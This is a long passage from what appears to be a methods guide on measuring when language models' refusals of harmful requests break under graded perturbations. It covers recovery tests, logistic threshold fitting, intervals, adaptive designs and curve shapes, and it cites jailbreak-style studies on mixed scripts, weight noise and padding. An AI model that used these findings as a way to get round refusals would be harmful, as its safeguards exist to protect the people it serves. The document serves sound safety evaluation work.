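Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, faced this problem with harmful requests that mixed languages. In a separate pass, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to recover the content of each prompt, and it succeeded on 70.4%. Restricting the analysis to recovered prompts moved one of their two estimates from 5.3 points to 4.6 and the other from 5.3 to 6.0. They treat the restricted analysis only as a sensitivity check, because the perturbation itself affects which prompts the model recovers. A sweep should likewise report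 the ASR over all requests as the main result, with the conditional rate and the number of requests it is based on next to it.

### Does restating a request show understanding?

A two-pass test shows that a model can say what a request means when asked, but not that it used that meaning when it answered the request. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a gap of this kind with ordinary concepts. Seven models, all old by now, correctly defined concepts such as a rhyme scheme 94.2% of the time, but when asked for an example of a concept they had just defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time.

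*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested the objection directly on harmful requests. The study covered ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters and three changes of spelling or script, such as the Arabic in Latin letters that many people use online. To measure whether a model recovered the meaning, Bin Safi showed it the altered request with four similar candidate meanings and recorded the probability it gave each one. The model wrote nothing, so it couldn't refuse. Some models couldn't reliably pick out even an exact copy of the text, and Bin Safi left those results out.

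In all 12 remaining combinations of model and script, the rate at which models identified a request's meaning was 22 to 80.5 percentage points higher than the rate at which they engaged with it, either by answering or by refusing. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters but engaged with 4% of them. Averaged over the ten models, more than half the answers in each altered script were about something else. Models refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they had identified, compared with 8% of the rest.

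The choice of recovery measure can therefore change a conditional rate severalfold. Qwen3-8B gave specific harmful content in 3 of its 200 answers to the Arabic requests written in Latin letters. It identified the meaning of 85.5% of a sample of these requests, and dividing by that share would give a conditional harm rate of about 2%. But it engaged with only 18%, and dividing by that share instead gives about 8%.

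Asking a model to restate a request can also change its answer. When Bin Safi had models rewrite the request in its usual script and then answer their own rewriting, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations. For Gemma 3 4B on romanised Hindi, the refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%. A tester should therefore run the refusal and recovery tests in separate conversations, so that the restatement doesn't affect the measured refusal rate.

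Jiang and colleagues judged recovery from the answer itself, which avoids the gap between the two passes. But Bin Safi points out that counting any refusal as proof of understanding is circular. A model that refused everything unfamiliar would get a perfect recovery score. Requiring the refusal to name the task fixes this, but misses models that understand the task and refuse without naming it.

With open models, a tester can examine the model's internal activity as it processes a request. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared three models' refusals of harmful requests in 23 languages. The average refusal rate fell from 87.9% in widely used languages to 43.9% in those with little training data. In most of those low-resource languages, the models' internal activity at the end of the prompt still separated harmful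 requests from harmless ones well. So the models often had some signal of harm when they began to answer but didn't refuse. The method can't show whether they also understood what they were being asked to do, which takes more than a signal of harm.

The objection matters most for heavily altered text, where Bin Safi found the widest gaps. It's weaker against RiskCueBench, whose prompts are in readable English. A model that gives task-specific harmful help has almost certainly used the meaning of the request. The rise in unsafe cooperation on RiskCueBench, if it's real, is therefore hard to explain by failed understanding.

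Failing a restatement test is more informative than passing one. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to write English summaries of requests and say whether the requests were harmful. Open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the goal of only 10% of the Igbo requests. If a model can't restate a request even when that is its only task, the fact that it gives few harmful answers is poor evidence that it is safe.

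Harmless controls provide a check on understanding that doesn't rely on restating or on refusals of harmful requests. If a model still carries out harmless requests at a given level, it can evidently read and act on text that is that distorted. Ceccatelli and colleagues made this comparison for spoken requests. When requests mixed two non-English languages instead of using a single language, help with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, while the ASR on harmful ones rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Loss of understanding alone would have lowered both. If help with harmless requests is a fair stand-in for recovery, the conditional harm rate rose from about 23% to 38%. The stand-in is imperfect because a model can understand a harmless request and still do it badly or refuse it by mistake. But if recovery fell at all, the rise in ASR means that the conditional harm rate went up.

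## Fitting the curve and estimating the threshold

A sweep gives one attack success rate (ASR) per level, but the ASR usually passes 5% somewhere between two levels. Fitting a curve lets the tester estimate where, using the answers from every level. The usual choice is the four-parameter logistic curve,

$$P(x)=f+\frac{c-f}{1+e^{-s(x-m)}},$$

where *P*(*x*) is the ASR at level *x*, *f* is the floor, *c* is the ceiling and *m* is the midpoint. The fourth parameter, *s*, controls the slope. At the midpoint, where the curve is steepest, the ASR rises at a rate of *s*(*c* − *f*)/4 per level.

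Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe a version of this curve that uses the logarithm of the dose, and call models of that family by far the most used in dose–response work. The logarithm suits a measured quantity such as the percentage of characters altered, but the plain version is easier to use with numbered levels that start at 0.

### A worked fit

Take an invented sweep of 100 requests at levels 0 to 5, with 1, 2, 6, 22, 41 and 47 harmful answers. Suppose the floor is 1% and the ceiling is 48%. The tester can then express each observed rate *p* as a share of the distance from floor to ceiling, *q* = (*p* − 0.01)/0.47. If the logistic curve is right, the log odds of *q* lie on a straight line:

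$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=s(x-m).$$

| Level | Harmful answers | *q* | Log odds | Fitted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | undefined | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1% | −3.83 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 10.6% | −2.13 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 22 | 44.7% | −0.21 | 22.2% |
| 4 | 41 | 85.1% | 1.74 | 41.0% |
| 5 | 47 | 97.9% | 3.83 | 46.9% |

At levels 1 and 5, a single answer more or less would move the log odds a long way, so it's safest to draw the line through levels 2 to 4. It rises by 1.94 per level and crosses zero at 3.1, which gives *s* = 1.94 and *m* = 3.1. To find the level at which the ASR reaches a target *t*, solve the curve for *x*:

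$$x_t=m-\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{c-t}{t-f}.$$

For a 5% target, this is 3.1 − ln(0.43/0.04)/1.94, or about 1.9.

Software normally estimates all four parameters together by maximum likelihood, searching for the values that make the observed counts most probable. Here, this method would produce almost the same curve.

It's worth checking whether the software reports a relative or an absolute threshold. The function that Ritz and colleagues provide returns a *relative* dose by default. For 5%, this is the level at which the ASR has risen 5% of the way from floor to ceiling. In this sweep, that is level 1.6, where the ASR is 3.35%. The *absolute* dose, which they consider more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes, is the level at which the ASR itself is 5%, here 1.9. At 50%, the relative dose is the curve's midpoint, level 3.1, but there is no absolute dose because the ceiling is 48%.

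### Why the floor and ceiling must be free

The floor can be above zero because the model helps with some requests in plain form, or because the judge wrongly flags some harmless answers. The ceiling can be below 100% because the model refuses some requests in any form or can't read them.

If the tester ignores this and fits a curve that runs from 0% to 100%, the midpoint moves from 3.1 to 4.8 and the 5% threshold from 1.9 to 1.4. Because the curve must rise to 100%, it is too shallow in the middle and too high at the end. It predicts 18% at level 3, where the sweep found 22%, and 54% at level 5, where the sweep found 47%.

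Some studies of AI models build these limits into the formula. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked models whether they could detect a pattern in images of varying contrast, and fitted

$$P(c)=1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}},$$

where *c* is the contrast. This starts at 0 and ends at 1, so it suits only a model that never reports a pattern in a blank image and never misses a strong one.

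Both limits of the curve can be far from 0 and 1. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed OpenAI's GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps, inserted some text partway through, and checked whether the run ended up producing a different kind of output from a twin run without the insertion. Two runs with no insertion ended differently about 35% of the time. With longer insertions, the rate levelled off near 67%. It passed 50% at about 40 tokens, which is only about 15 percentage points above the rate with no insertion.

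One stray answer can distort a curve whose ceiling is wrongly fixed. Wichmann and Hill give an example with six blocks of 50 trials, in which an observer answers correctly on every trial at the strongest stimulus except the last, when they blink and guess wrongly. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, that one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. With a free ceiling, the slope hardly changes. In their simulations, collecting more trials narrowed the intervals around the biased estimates but didn't reduce the bias from a fixed ceiling.

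Wichmann and Hill let the ceiling vary only between 94% and 100%, because attentive people seldom miss an obvious stimulus. That range would be far too narrow for a refusal sweep. But estimating the ceiling from the data requires measurements near the plateau, according to a discussion of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting such curves. If the invented sweep had stopped at level 4, a curve with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of about 4.2 would also have fitted acceptably. The highest observed rate can't be used as the ceiling, because the curve may still be rising there.

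### An interval for the threshold

The 6% at level 2 comes from only six answers. The 95% Wilson interval, which works better for small rates than the textbook formula, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with *z* = 1.96. For 6 out of 100 it runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. At level 1 it runs from 0.6% to 7.0%, and at level 3 from 15% to 31%. The ASR has clearly passed 5% by level 3, but it may have done so before level 1.

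To turn this into an interval for the threshold, the tester can again draw whole requests with replacement, a method called the *bootstrap*. For each of a few thousand samples drawn this way, the tester refits the curve and finds where it reaches 5%. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The interval depends on which requests broke at which levels, which the totals don't show. It would run from about 1.0 to 2.2 if every request that broke at one level also broke at every higher level, and if the tester joined the observed rates with straight lines instead of fitting a logistic curve. The standard errors from fitting software are less trustworthy, because the software usually treats the six answers to one request as independent.

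Some draws may produce a curve that never crosses 5% within the tested levels. Discarding them makes the interval too narrow, so the tester should count them as lying beyond the end of the scale and report how many there were. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how strongly one has to alter a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Pinto decided in advance to exclude any result for which more than 10% of the draws had no usable crossing, and this ruled out one result, at 12%.

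### Why the low threshold is the harder one

At the midpoint of the invented curve, the model already gives harmful assistance on almost a quarter of the requests. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know the perturbation level at which harmful assistance starts, and the midpoint can be a poor guide to it. A model with the same floor, ceiling and midpoint but a slope parameter of 1 instead of 1.94 would give harmful assistance on 5% of requests at level 0.7 instead of 1.9.

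The 5% threshold is harder to estimate than the midpoint because the curve is flatter there. The ASR rises by 23 percentage points per level at the midpoint but by only 7 at the threshold. With 100 requests, the standard error of the rate is about 4.3 points at the midpoint and 2.2 points at the threshold. Dividing each by the local slope gives an error of about 0.19 levels for the midpoint and 0.31 for the threshold, if each estimate relied on answers at only one level. Testers can improve the threshold estimate by adding requests and levels around the low end of the curve rather than the middle.

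Food-safety assessors face a similar problem and report how low the true dose might be. *Assessment of the Conclusions of the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Meeting*, which concerns plant toxins called tropane alkaloids, describes a plan to calculate a 90% interval around the dose that produces a chosen effect. The lower end of that interval is called the BMDL (the lower bound of the benchmark dose). The equivalent for the invented sweep is about level 1.0, so a developer who wanted to be reasonably sure of staying below 5% would use that level instead of 1.9.

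### When a logistic curve is the wrong model

There's no strong theoretical reason for refusals to follow an S-shaped curve. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives an S-shaped curve for a decision-maker who balances accuracy against the effort of telling similar stimuli apart, when one choice becomes steadily more rewarding as the stimulus gets stronger. Progressively corrupting a request doesn't fit that description.

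The choice of S-shaped function can also affect the estimate. Pinto compared the midpoints of the same model in a chat and as an agent that uses tools. The estimated difference between them varied by up to a factor of three depending on the function, although its direction stayed the same. The four-parameter logistic curve, which Pinto had chosen in advance, fit best in only one of five cases. A tester can fit a second function and report both thresholds if they differ.

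*Monotone regression* assumes only that the ASR never falls as the level rises. Where a rate is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and repeats this until no falls remain. Rates of 4% and 2% at neighbouring levels would both become 3%. The invented rates already rise at every step, so they stay unchanged, and a straight line between levels 1 and 2 reaches 5% at level 1.75. Monotone regression is a good choice when there are few levels or the curve has an odd shape. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) uses a more elaborate monotone method for drug doses. It simulates seven rising curves that all reach the same risk at the same dose, including a straight line, a square root and an exponential. A single logistic curve would fit some of them badly.

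If the ASR really does fall at high levels, monotone regression hides the fall. In the earlier invented sweep of 200 requests, the ASR was 35%, 22% and 5% at levels 4, 5 and 6, but monotone regression would report 20.7% at all three.

A *mixed model* gives each request its own threshold. Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, describe a simple version for experiments with people. For a sweep, with requests in place of people, it becomes

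$$P_i(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x-m_i)}},$$

where *m*ᵢ is the midpoint for request *i*, and the midpoints follow a bell curve. This is the right tool for finding out how much requests differ or which of them break early, and it works best with repeated answers to each request.

The threshold for a typical request can differ from the threshold for the whole set. Suppose the requests' midpoints average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and each request has a steep curve with *s* = 4. A typical request reaches a 5% chance of harmful assistance at level 2.3, but the average over all requests reaches 5% at about level 1.2 because the most fragile requests break much earlier. A safety decision usually concerns the average. The simple model also assumes that every request breaks eventually, which poorly describes a sweep where 53 of 100 requests get no harmful assistance even at the top level. The tester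 could add to the model a separate group of requests that never break.

If the ASR rises to a peak and then falls, the tester needs a model that can do the same. Ritz and colleagues include several, designed for chemicals that stimulate growth at low doses and suppress it at high ones. A more natural choice for a refusal sweep is to fit a falling logistic curve to task recovery and a rising one to the conditional harm rate, then multiply them to get the ASR. This takes at least six parameters, so six ASRs alone aren't enough to fit it, and the tester has to measure recovery separately. A peaked curve can also cross 5% twice, once rising and once falling. The threshold to report is the crossing at the lower perturbation strength.

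Pinto shows how badly an ordinary fit can go wrong on such a curve. In one model, the measured response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, after the model's output had become incoherent. The software fitted a descending curve and placed the midpoint at 37.1, an untested dose. This made the agent appear less sensitive to the change than the chat version, by 20.4 units of dose. Judged by where the data first crossed 0.5, the agent appeared more sensitive, by 3.6 units. Pinto excluded the case from the main results. Plotting the raw rates under the fitted curve would make this kind of failure obvious.

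### Thresholds outside the tested range

If the ASR stays below 5% at every level, the tester reports the threshold as "not reached by level 5", along with the count and interval at each level. Entering 5 as the threshold would make the model look weaker than it may be, and leaving such models out of a comparison would exclude the most robust ones. Methods from survival analysis can handle these results, because medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

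A "not reached" result also doesn't establish that the true rate is below 5%. If one of 100 requests gets a harmful answer at the top level, the Wilson interval extends to 5.4%. If a model exceeds 5% on unchanged requests, there is no threshold to estimate, and the tester can report the level 0 rate instead.

Kaplanski's study includes several of these outcomes. Kaplanski reported that when the model could see only the latest 12,000 characters, neither of two measures of lasting change reached 50% at any dose up to 400 tokens. When the model could see the whole history, the stricter measure reached 51% at 1,500 tokens, with an interval of 41% to 61%, then fell to 32% at 2,000 tokens and rose to 41% at 3,000. Kaplanski gave only a rough range for the half-effect dose, between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

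Extending a fitted curve past the last level to find a threshold that the sweep didn't reach is unreliable. Suppose the tester had stopped the invented sweep at level 3, with 1, 2, 6 and 22 harmful answers, and fitted a curve running from 0% to 100%. Those four levels contain almost no information about the ceiling, so the curve matches all four rates well but predicts 77% at level 5, where the rate in the full sweep was 47%.

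Extending a straight line from the bottom of the curve can overestimate the threshold. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) gives the example of a logistic curve that starts at 4.7% and reaches 10% at a dose of 1.004. A straight line with the same starting slope doesn't reach 10% until 1.455. Because the curve gets steeper after the start, a safety limit based on the line would be 45% too high.

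Pinto's rule for when to fit a curve is a sensible precaution. It requires at least five doses, a highest dose at least four times the lowest, and a midpoint between tested doses. Only one of 25 earlier pairs of dose series met these requirements. For a refusal sweep, the tester should also require levels on both sides of the 5% threshold.

### Choosing levels during the test

An adaptive method uses the answers so far to choose the next level, so it collects fewer answers at levels where the result is obvious. In the invented sweep, the 200 answers at levels 4 and 5 provide little information about where the ASR passes 5%.

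The simplest adaptive method is the *staircase*, which researchers use to find the faintest stimulus that a person can detect. For refusals it would work like this:

1. Send a request at a middle level.
2. If the answer gives harmful assistance, go down one level. Otherwise, go up one level.
3. Send a new request at that level and repeat.
4. After a set number of changes of direction, average the levels at which the direction changed.

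This staircase converges on the level where half the answers are harmful. The invented sweep has no such level, so the staircase would climb to level 5 and stay near it. Researchers can target a different rate by changing the rule for moving between levels. If the tester goes down after any harmful answer but goes up only after *k* non-harmful answers in a row, the staircase settles where *p*, the rate of harmful answers, satisfies (1 − *p*)ᵏ = 0.5. Targeting a rate of 5% requires a *k* of 13 or 14, so each step up takes at least 13 answers.

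QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, uses all the previous answers instead of only the last few:

1. Assign a starting probability to each possible threshold, and assume values for the slope, floor and ceiling.
2. Send a request at the level that is currently the most probable threshold.
3. Multiply the probability of each candidate threshold by the chance that it would have produced the answer received, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
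4. Repeat until the remaining range is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 are initially equally likely, and the curve has the same shape as the fitted one. At level 2, the chance of a harmful answer is 19.5% if the threshold is 1, 5% if it is 2 and 1.6% if it is 3. A harmful answer raises the probability that the threshold is 1 from 33% to 75%, while any other answer lowers it only to 29%. Near a 5% threshold, about 19 in 20 answers are not harmful, so an adaptive method can't estimate a threshold this low quickly.

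Kristensen and colleagues simulated experiments with 25 to 100 participants and 25 to 100 trials each, and compared a staircase against levels chosen at random in advance. The staircase estimated the midpoint somewhat better than the random levels when the participants were all alike, and about equally well when they differed. But it tended to overestimate the slope, especially in small experiments. If a few lucky answers make the rate near the top of the curve look too high, the staircase moves down and collects too little more data there to correct the mistake, and the reverse happens near the bottom.

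In safety testing, this bias can make a model look more robust than it is. If the estimated slope of the invented curve were 20% too steep, the 5% threshold would move from 1.9 to 2.1. Methods that focus on the threshold and slope may also provide little information about the floor and ceiling. In *ALINE* (2025), the QUEST+ method performed less well when the aim was to estimate those limits, because it kept choosing levels suited to the threshold and slope.

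Adaptive methods can badly misestimate the threshold when the curve has a peak. In the earlier sweep of 200 requests, the ASR passed 5% just above level 2 and was back down to 5% at level 6. If QUEST started at level 6, about 5% of the answers would be harmful, which is the target rate for the threshold. It could settle on level 6, almost four levels too high, without testing the levels where the ASR is highest.

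Adaptive tests also work poorly when conditions change during testing. Kristensen and colleagues warn that learning and fatigue can change a person's true performance during a test. A language model doesn't get tired, but its provider may update it during the test, or the tester may switch judges. In a fixed sweep with the answers collected in random order, such a change affects all levels about equally. In an adaptive test, the early and late answers come from different levels, so the tester can't separate the effect of the change from that of the perturbation.

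Occasional odd answers distort the threshold estimate less if the tester keeps every answer and fits a curve at the end. *Psychophysics with children* simulated lapses of attention and found that they distorted thresholds from a curve fitted afterwards less than thresholds from a staircase's average or QUEST's own estimate.

For most refusal sweeps, fixed levels are better because they test the same requests at every level and can reveal a peak. An adaptive method makes more sense when each answer is expensive (for example, because an expert has to grade it) and an earlier fixed sweep of the same model has shown that the curve only rises. Even then, the tester should send some requests at the lowest and highest levels throughout the run to estimate the floor and ceiling and check for drift in the answers.

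## The curve shapes that experiments find

Graded tests have produced curves of roughly six shapes. The rates in this table are invented.

| Shape | ASR at levels 0 to 6 (%) | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 1, 6, 12, 19, 26, 33, 40 | Each step adds some risk, and no level marks a boundary |
| Sharp step | 1, 1, 2, 2, 44, 45, 45 | The requests that can break do so at about the same level |
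| Early plateau | 1, 19, 29, 30, 31, 30, 31 | Light perturbation breaks nearly every request that any level will break |
| Rise then fall | 1, 5, 18, 34, 21, 10, 4 | The model stops refusing, then stops understanding |
| Flat | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | The refusals are robust, or the perturbation doesn't touch what they depend on |
| Irregular | 2, 14, 6, 21, 9, 24, 12 | The levels are out of order, or there are too few requests |

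Much of the evidence comes from graded changes to something other than the request, such as source documents, surrounding text or the model's weights.

### How many levels it takes

Three levels are too few to tell a sudden jump from a steady climb. The invented sweep ran 100 requests at each level from 0 to 5 and produced 1, 2, 6, 22, 41 and 47 harmful answers. A tester who ran only levels 0, 3 and 5, and called them low, medium and high, would see a steady climb of 1%, 22% and 47%. Running only levels 1, 4 and 5 would give 2%, 41% and 47%, which looks like a jump followed by a plateau.

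With *n* evenly spaced levels, a jump between two neighbours shows only that the rise took up no more than 1/(*n* − 1) of the scale. That is half the scale with three levels and a sixth with seven. On a logistic curve, the ASR climbs from 10% to 90% of the way between floor and ceiling over

$$\frac{2\ln 9}{s}\approx\frac{4.4}{s}$$

levels. For the curve fitted to that sweep, where *s* was 1.94, this is about 2.3 levels, so two tested levels that were three apart could miss the whole climb.

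A tester needs about six levels to tell a step from a slope: two before the rise, two within it and two after it. Identifying a plateau takes a third level at the top, because two equal rates could lie on either side of a peak. Identifying a peak takes two levels beyond it, so that the fall doesn't rest on a single rate. Seven or eight levels are therefore reasonable for a first sweep. If the rate jumps between two levels, a second run with new levels between them will show how abrupt the jump is.

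Fewer dose levels are enough to show whether refusal rises or falls. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) pushed the internal state of eight models along a direction linked to refusal. Half the dose always moved the refusal rate the same way as the full dose, but by less. Resampling the data gave a probability of 0.99 to 1.00 that refusal kept moving the same way as the dose increased. This is good evidence of a consistent trend, but the results would fit a straight line, a curve or a step between the two doses.

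### RefusalBench

The three-level curves in *RefusalBench* show how the design of a scale can affect the result. The benchmark's questions are harmless, and a model should refuse when the source documents are too flawed to support an answer. *RefusalBench* uses 176 perturbation strategies, about ten for each combination of six kinds of flaw and three intensities. The flaws include ambiguity, contradiction and missing information. The strategies produced 1,600 test items from 100 questions with a single source document and 1,506 from 100 questions with several.

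The study covered more than 30 models and published intensity curves for nine leading ones. The average 47-point rise in refusals from low to medium intensity comes from these curves. The published error rates, which combine medium and high intensity, show how much the models differed:

| Share of questions declined | One document, low | One document, medium and high | Several documents, low | Several documents, medium and high |
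|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 95.7% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 78.5% | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2% | 89.1% | 26.4% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 89.9% | 53.6% | 70.3% |
| Average of all nine | 34.3% | 87.4% | 46.1% | 65.1% |

The scale is designed so that the correct response changes from answering to refusing between low and medium intensity. The documents still support an answer at low intensity but not at medium or high, so a perfect model would refuse 0% of the questions at low intensity and 100% at the other two levels. The researchers suggest that models have a critical detection threshold, but the same curve would result if models followed the designers' boundary and made some mistakes on either side.

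The 47 points must come from the single-document test. With several documents, the average refusal rate at medium and high combined was only 19 points above the rate at low. If models have a detection threshold, it is much less sharp when they have several documents to compare.

On the multi-document test in *RefusalBench*, some models' refusal rates levelled off. GPT-4o's rose by only 1 point from medium to high intensity, which the researchers take as a sign that its detection mechanism had saturated. But GPT-4o already declined 89% of the questions at low intensity, where it should have answered, so its rate had little room to rise. The mix of flaws also changed between levels, as questions that asked for a level of detail the documents didn't provide made up 20% of the medium items and 9% of the high ones. On average, models answered more than half of these questions, which would lower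 the refusal rate at medium intensity.

The 47 points can't be used to predict where refusals of harmful requests will break. A steep curve in *RefusalBench* is mostly a success, because the model should switch from answering to refusing as intensity rises, but a steep rise in ASR in a harmful-request sweep is a failure, because the model should refuse at every level. Some lessons about method still apply to harmful-request sweeps. Models can start from very different rates, so a curve needs to include level 0. A plateau near 0% or 100% may only mean that the rate can't go any lower or higher. Models that wrongly refused least also tended to miss more of the refusals they should have made (a correlation of −0.78 on the single-document test), which is another reason to run harmless controls.

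### Sharp steps

The clearest reports of a step come from experiments that add noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open models in random directions, in 20 increments along each axis, and sent the same 80 harmful requests each time. The models stayed about as safe as before near the original weights, a flat region that Peng and colleagues call a "safety basin". Further out, the attack success rate (ASR) rose abruptly, like a step function. Performance on ordinary tasks declined gradually.

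They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. They also report that the output was still fluent where the attack success rate was high, and that other scoring methods gave the same pattern. Nonsense output is therefore unlikely to have produced the step, although fluent answers aren't always useful.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as for safety. The basins appeared mainly when the researchers scored each answer as pass or fail. The curve was smooth when they based scores on the probabilities the model assigned. A model with 0.5 billion parameters had a smooth curve even with pass-or-fail scoring.

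With pass-or-fail scoring, a sweep at temperature 0 can show an abrupt break for each request even if the probability of refusal changes gradually. Suppose a model can start its answer only with a refusal or with help. If the probability of refusal falls from 99% to 51%, the answer still starts with a refusal, but at 49% it starts with help. Chen and colleagues argue that this effect doesn't fully explain the basins, because the models' wording often changed inside a basin while their final answers stayed correct.

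A step in the average also requires the requests to break at about the same level. That is plausible for weight noise, because every request goes to the same damaged model. Corrupting the text damages each request separately, so a sharp step in an ordinary sweep would be more surprising. If one appears, the tester should first check whether the kind of perturbation changes at that level, as it did at level 5 of Golsefid's ladder.

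### Noise inside looped models

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, added noise to the internal state of eight small models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Of the five models in which the prompt enters the loop only once, four gave intact answers until the noise was as large as the state, and the fifth until it was half that size. When the noise was twice as large as the state, the models misread requests and refused unreliably. When it was four times as large, they produced broken or unrelated text.

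Harmful answers never exceeded 4% in the safety tests, so their curve would be almost flat, while a curve of all non-refusals would rise steeply.

Even noise fifty times the size of the state had little effect on the other three models, because they start each loop from a random state, receive the prompt again on every pass, and are trained to reach the same result from any starting point. The noise changed something they had learned to ignore and left their copy of the prompt intact. A flat curve is evidence of robust refusals only if the perturbation can affect the model, and measuring performance on harmless requests is one way to check this.

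### Gradual rises and plateaus

For the spoken requests with invented words, ASR rose gradually from 18.4% to 24.6% over four levels. *Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, 2026) reports a much larger rise for one open model, from 2% to 77% over five levels of rewording. In that study, a request counted as broken if any of eight answers was unsafe.

Counting a request as a failure if any of several attempts gets a harmful answer changes the shape of a curve as well as its height. If every request has the same chance of getting harmful assistance at a given perturbation strength, and the attempts are independent, single-answer rates of 1%, 10%, 30% and 50% become about 8%, 57%, 94% and 99.6% with eight attempts. A fairly steady climb becomes a steep rise and an early plateau. Two curves are therefore comparable only if they were measured with the same number of attempts per request.

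The curve's shape can also depend on what the tester varies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* strengthened several internal directions, each linked to a different reason for refusing. Refusals rose steeply and levelled off at low strengths for directions linked to safety and content policy, but rose more gradually and levelled off at higher strengths for those linked to a lack of ability or an unclear request. A steep curve for one perturbation is therefore weak evidence of a steep curve for another in the same model.

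A plateau in ASR may mean that the model refuses the remaining requests whatever form they take. It can also occur when the model recovers fewer requests at each level but refuses a smaller share of those it recovers. For example, if the model recovers 80%, 60% and 40% of the requests over three levels and gives harmful assistance on 30%, 40% and 60% of those it recovers, the ASR is 24% at every level.

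### Four models, four curves

Adding random tokens after a harmful task led to four different patterns in the study by Hadeliya and colleagues:

| Model | Refusal rate as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, then was lower at 800,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens |
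| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |

Grok 4 Fast's falling refusal rate didn't lead to more harm, because the model could no longer complete the tasks. The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives the final rate as about 10%, while the results section gives it as half the original 80%.

DeepSeek-V3.1's score on harmful tasks, which measures how much of each task the agent completed, rose as padding increased to 50,000 tokens, then fell back to about its starting level with more padding. The score fell as refusals rose, and the model could still do most of the harmless tasks. A curve can therefore peak because the model starts refusing again, although failed understanding is the more obvious explanation.

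GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose as its performance on harmless tasks fell. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals they recorded. If so, the rise is weak evidence of how well the model recognises harm.

Small samples produce irregular curves too. These results come from 44 tasks, so a refusal rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, and an isolated dip of 10 points could be chance. A tester who finds a larger dip can collect new answers to the same texts. If the dip remains, a few odd texts may have caused it, so the tester can then try a new set of perturbed texts at the same level. A dip that survives both checks suggests that the level is easier for the model, as some higher severities of glass blur were.

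### Why a smooth average can hide sudden breaks

A gradual curve for a whole set of requests doesn't show that any single request breaks gradually. Suppose request *i* gets a refusal every time below level *T*ᵢ and harmful assistance every time from that level up. The pooled ASR over *n* requests is then

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[T_i\le x],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if request *i* has broken by level *x* and 0 otherwise. Each break raises the ASR by only 1/*n*. With 200 requests, that is half a percentage point, so the curve looks smooth if the breaking levels are spread out.

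If every request breaks in a single step, and the breaking levels follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the pooled curve is close to a logistic curve with a slope parameter of about 1.7/*σ*. The slope then measures only how much the requests' breaking levels differ. The pooled curve could be identical if all the requests instead had the same gradually rising chance of getting harmful assistance.

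A tester can separate the two cases by sending each request several times. In this invented example, the tester sends each of ten requests ten times at every level. Each cell in the last two columns lists the number of harmful answers to each request, in order from request 1 to request 10.

| Level | Pooled ASR | If each request breaks suddenly | If every request breaks gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
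| 1 | 10% | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 2, 3, 5, 2, 3, 1, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 50% | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 6, 5, 7, 3, 5, 6, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 70% | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 8, 6, 7, 9, 7, 5, 8, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 90% | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 9, 10, 9, 8, 9, 10, 8, 9, 9, 9 |

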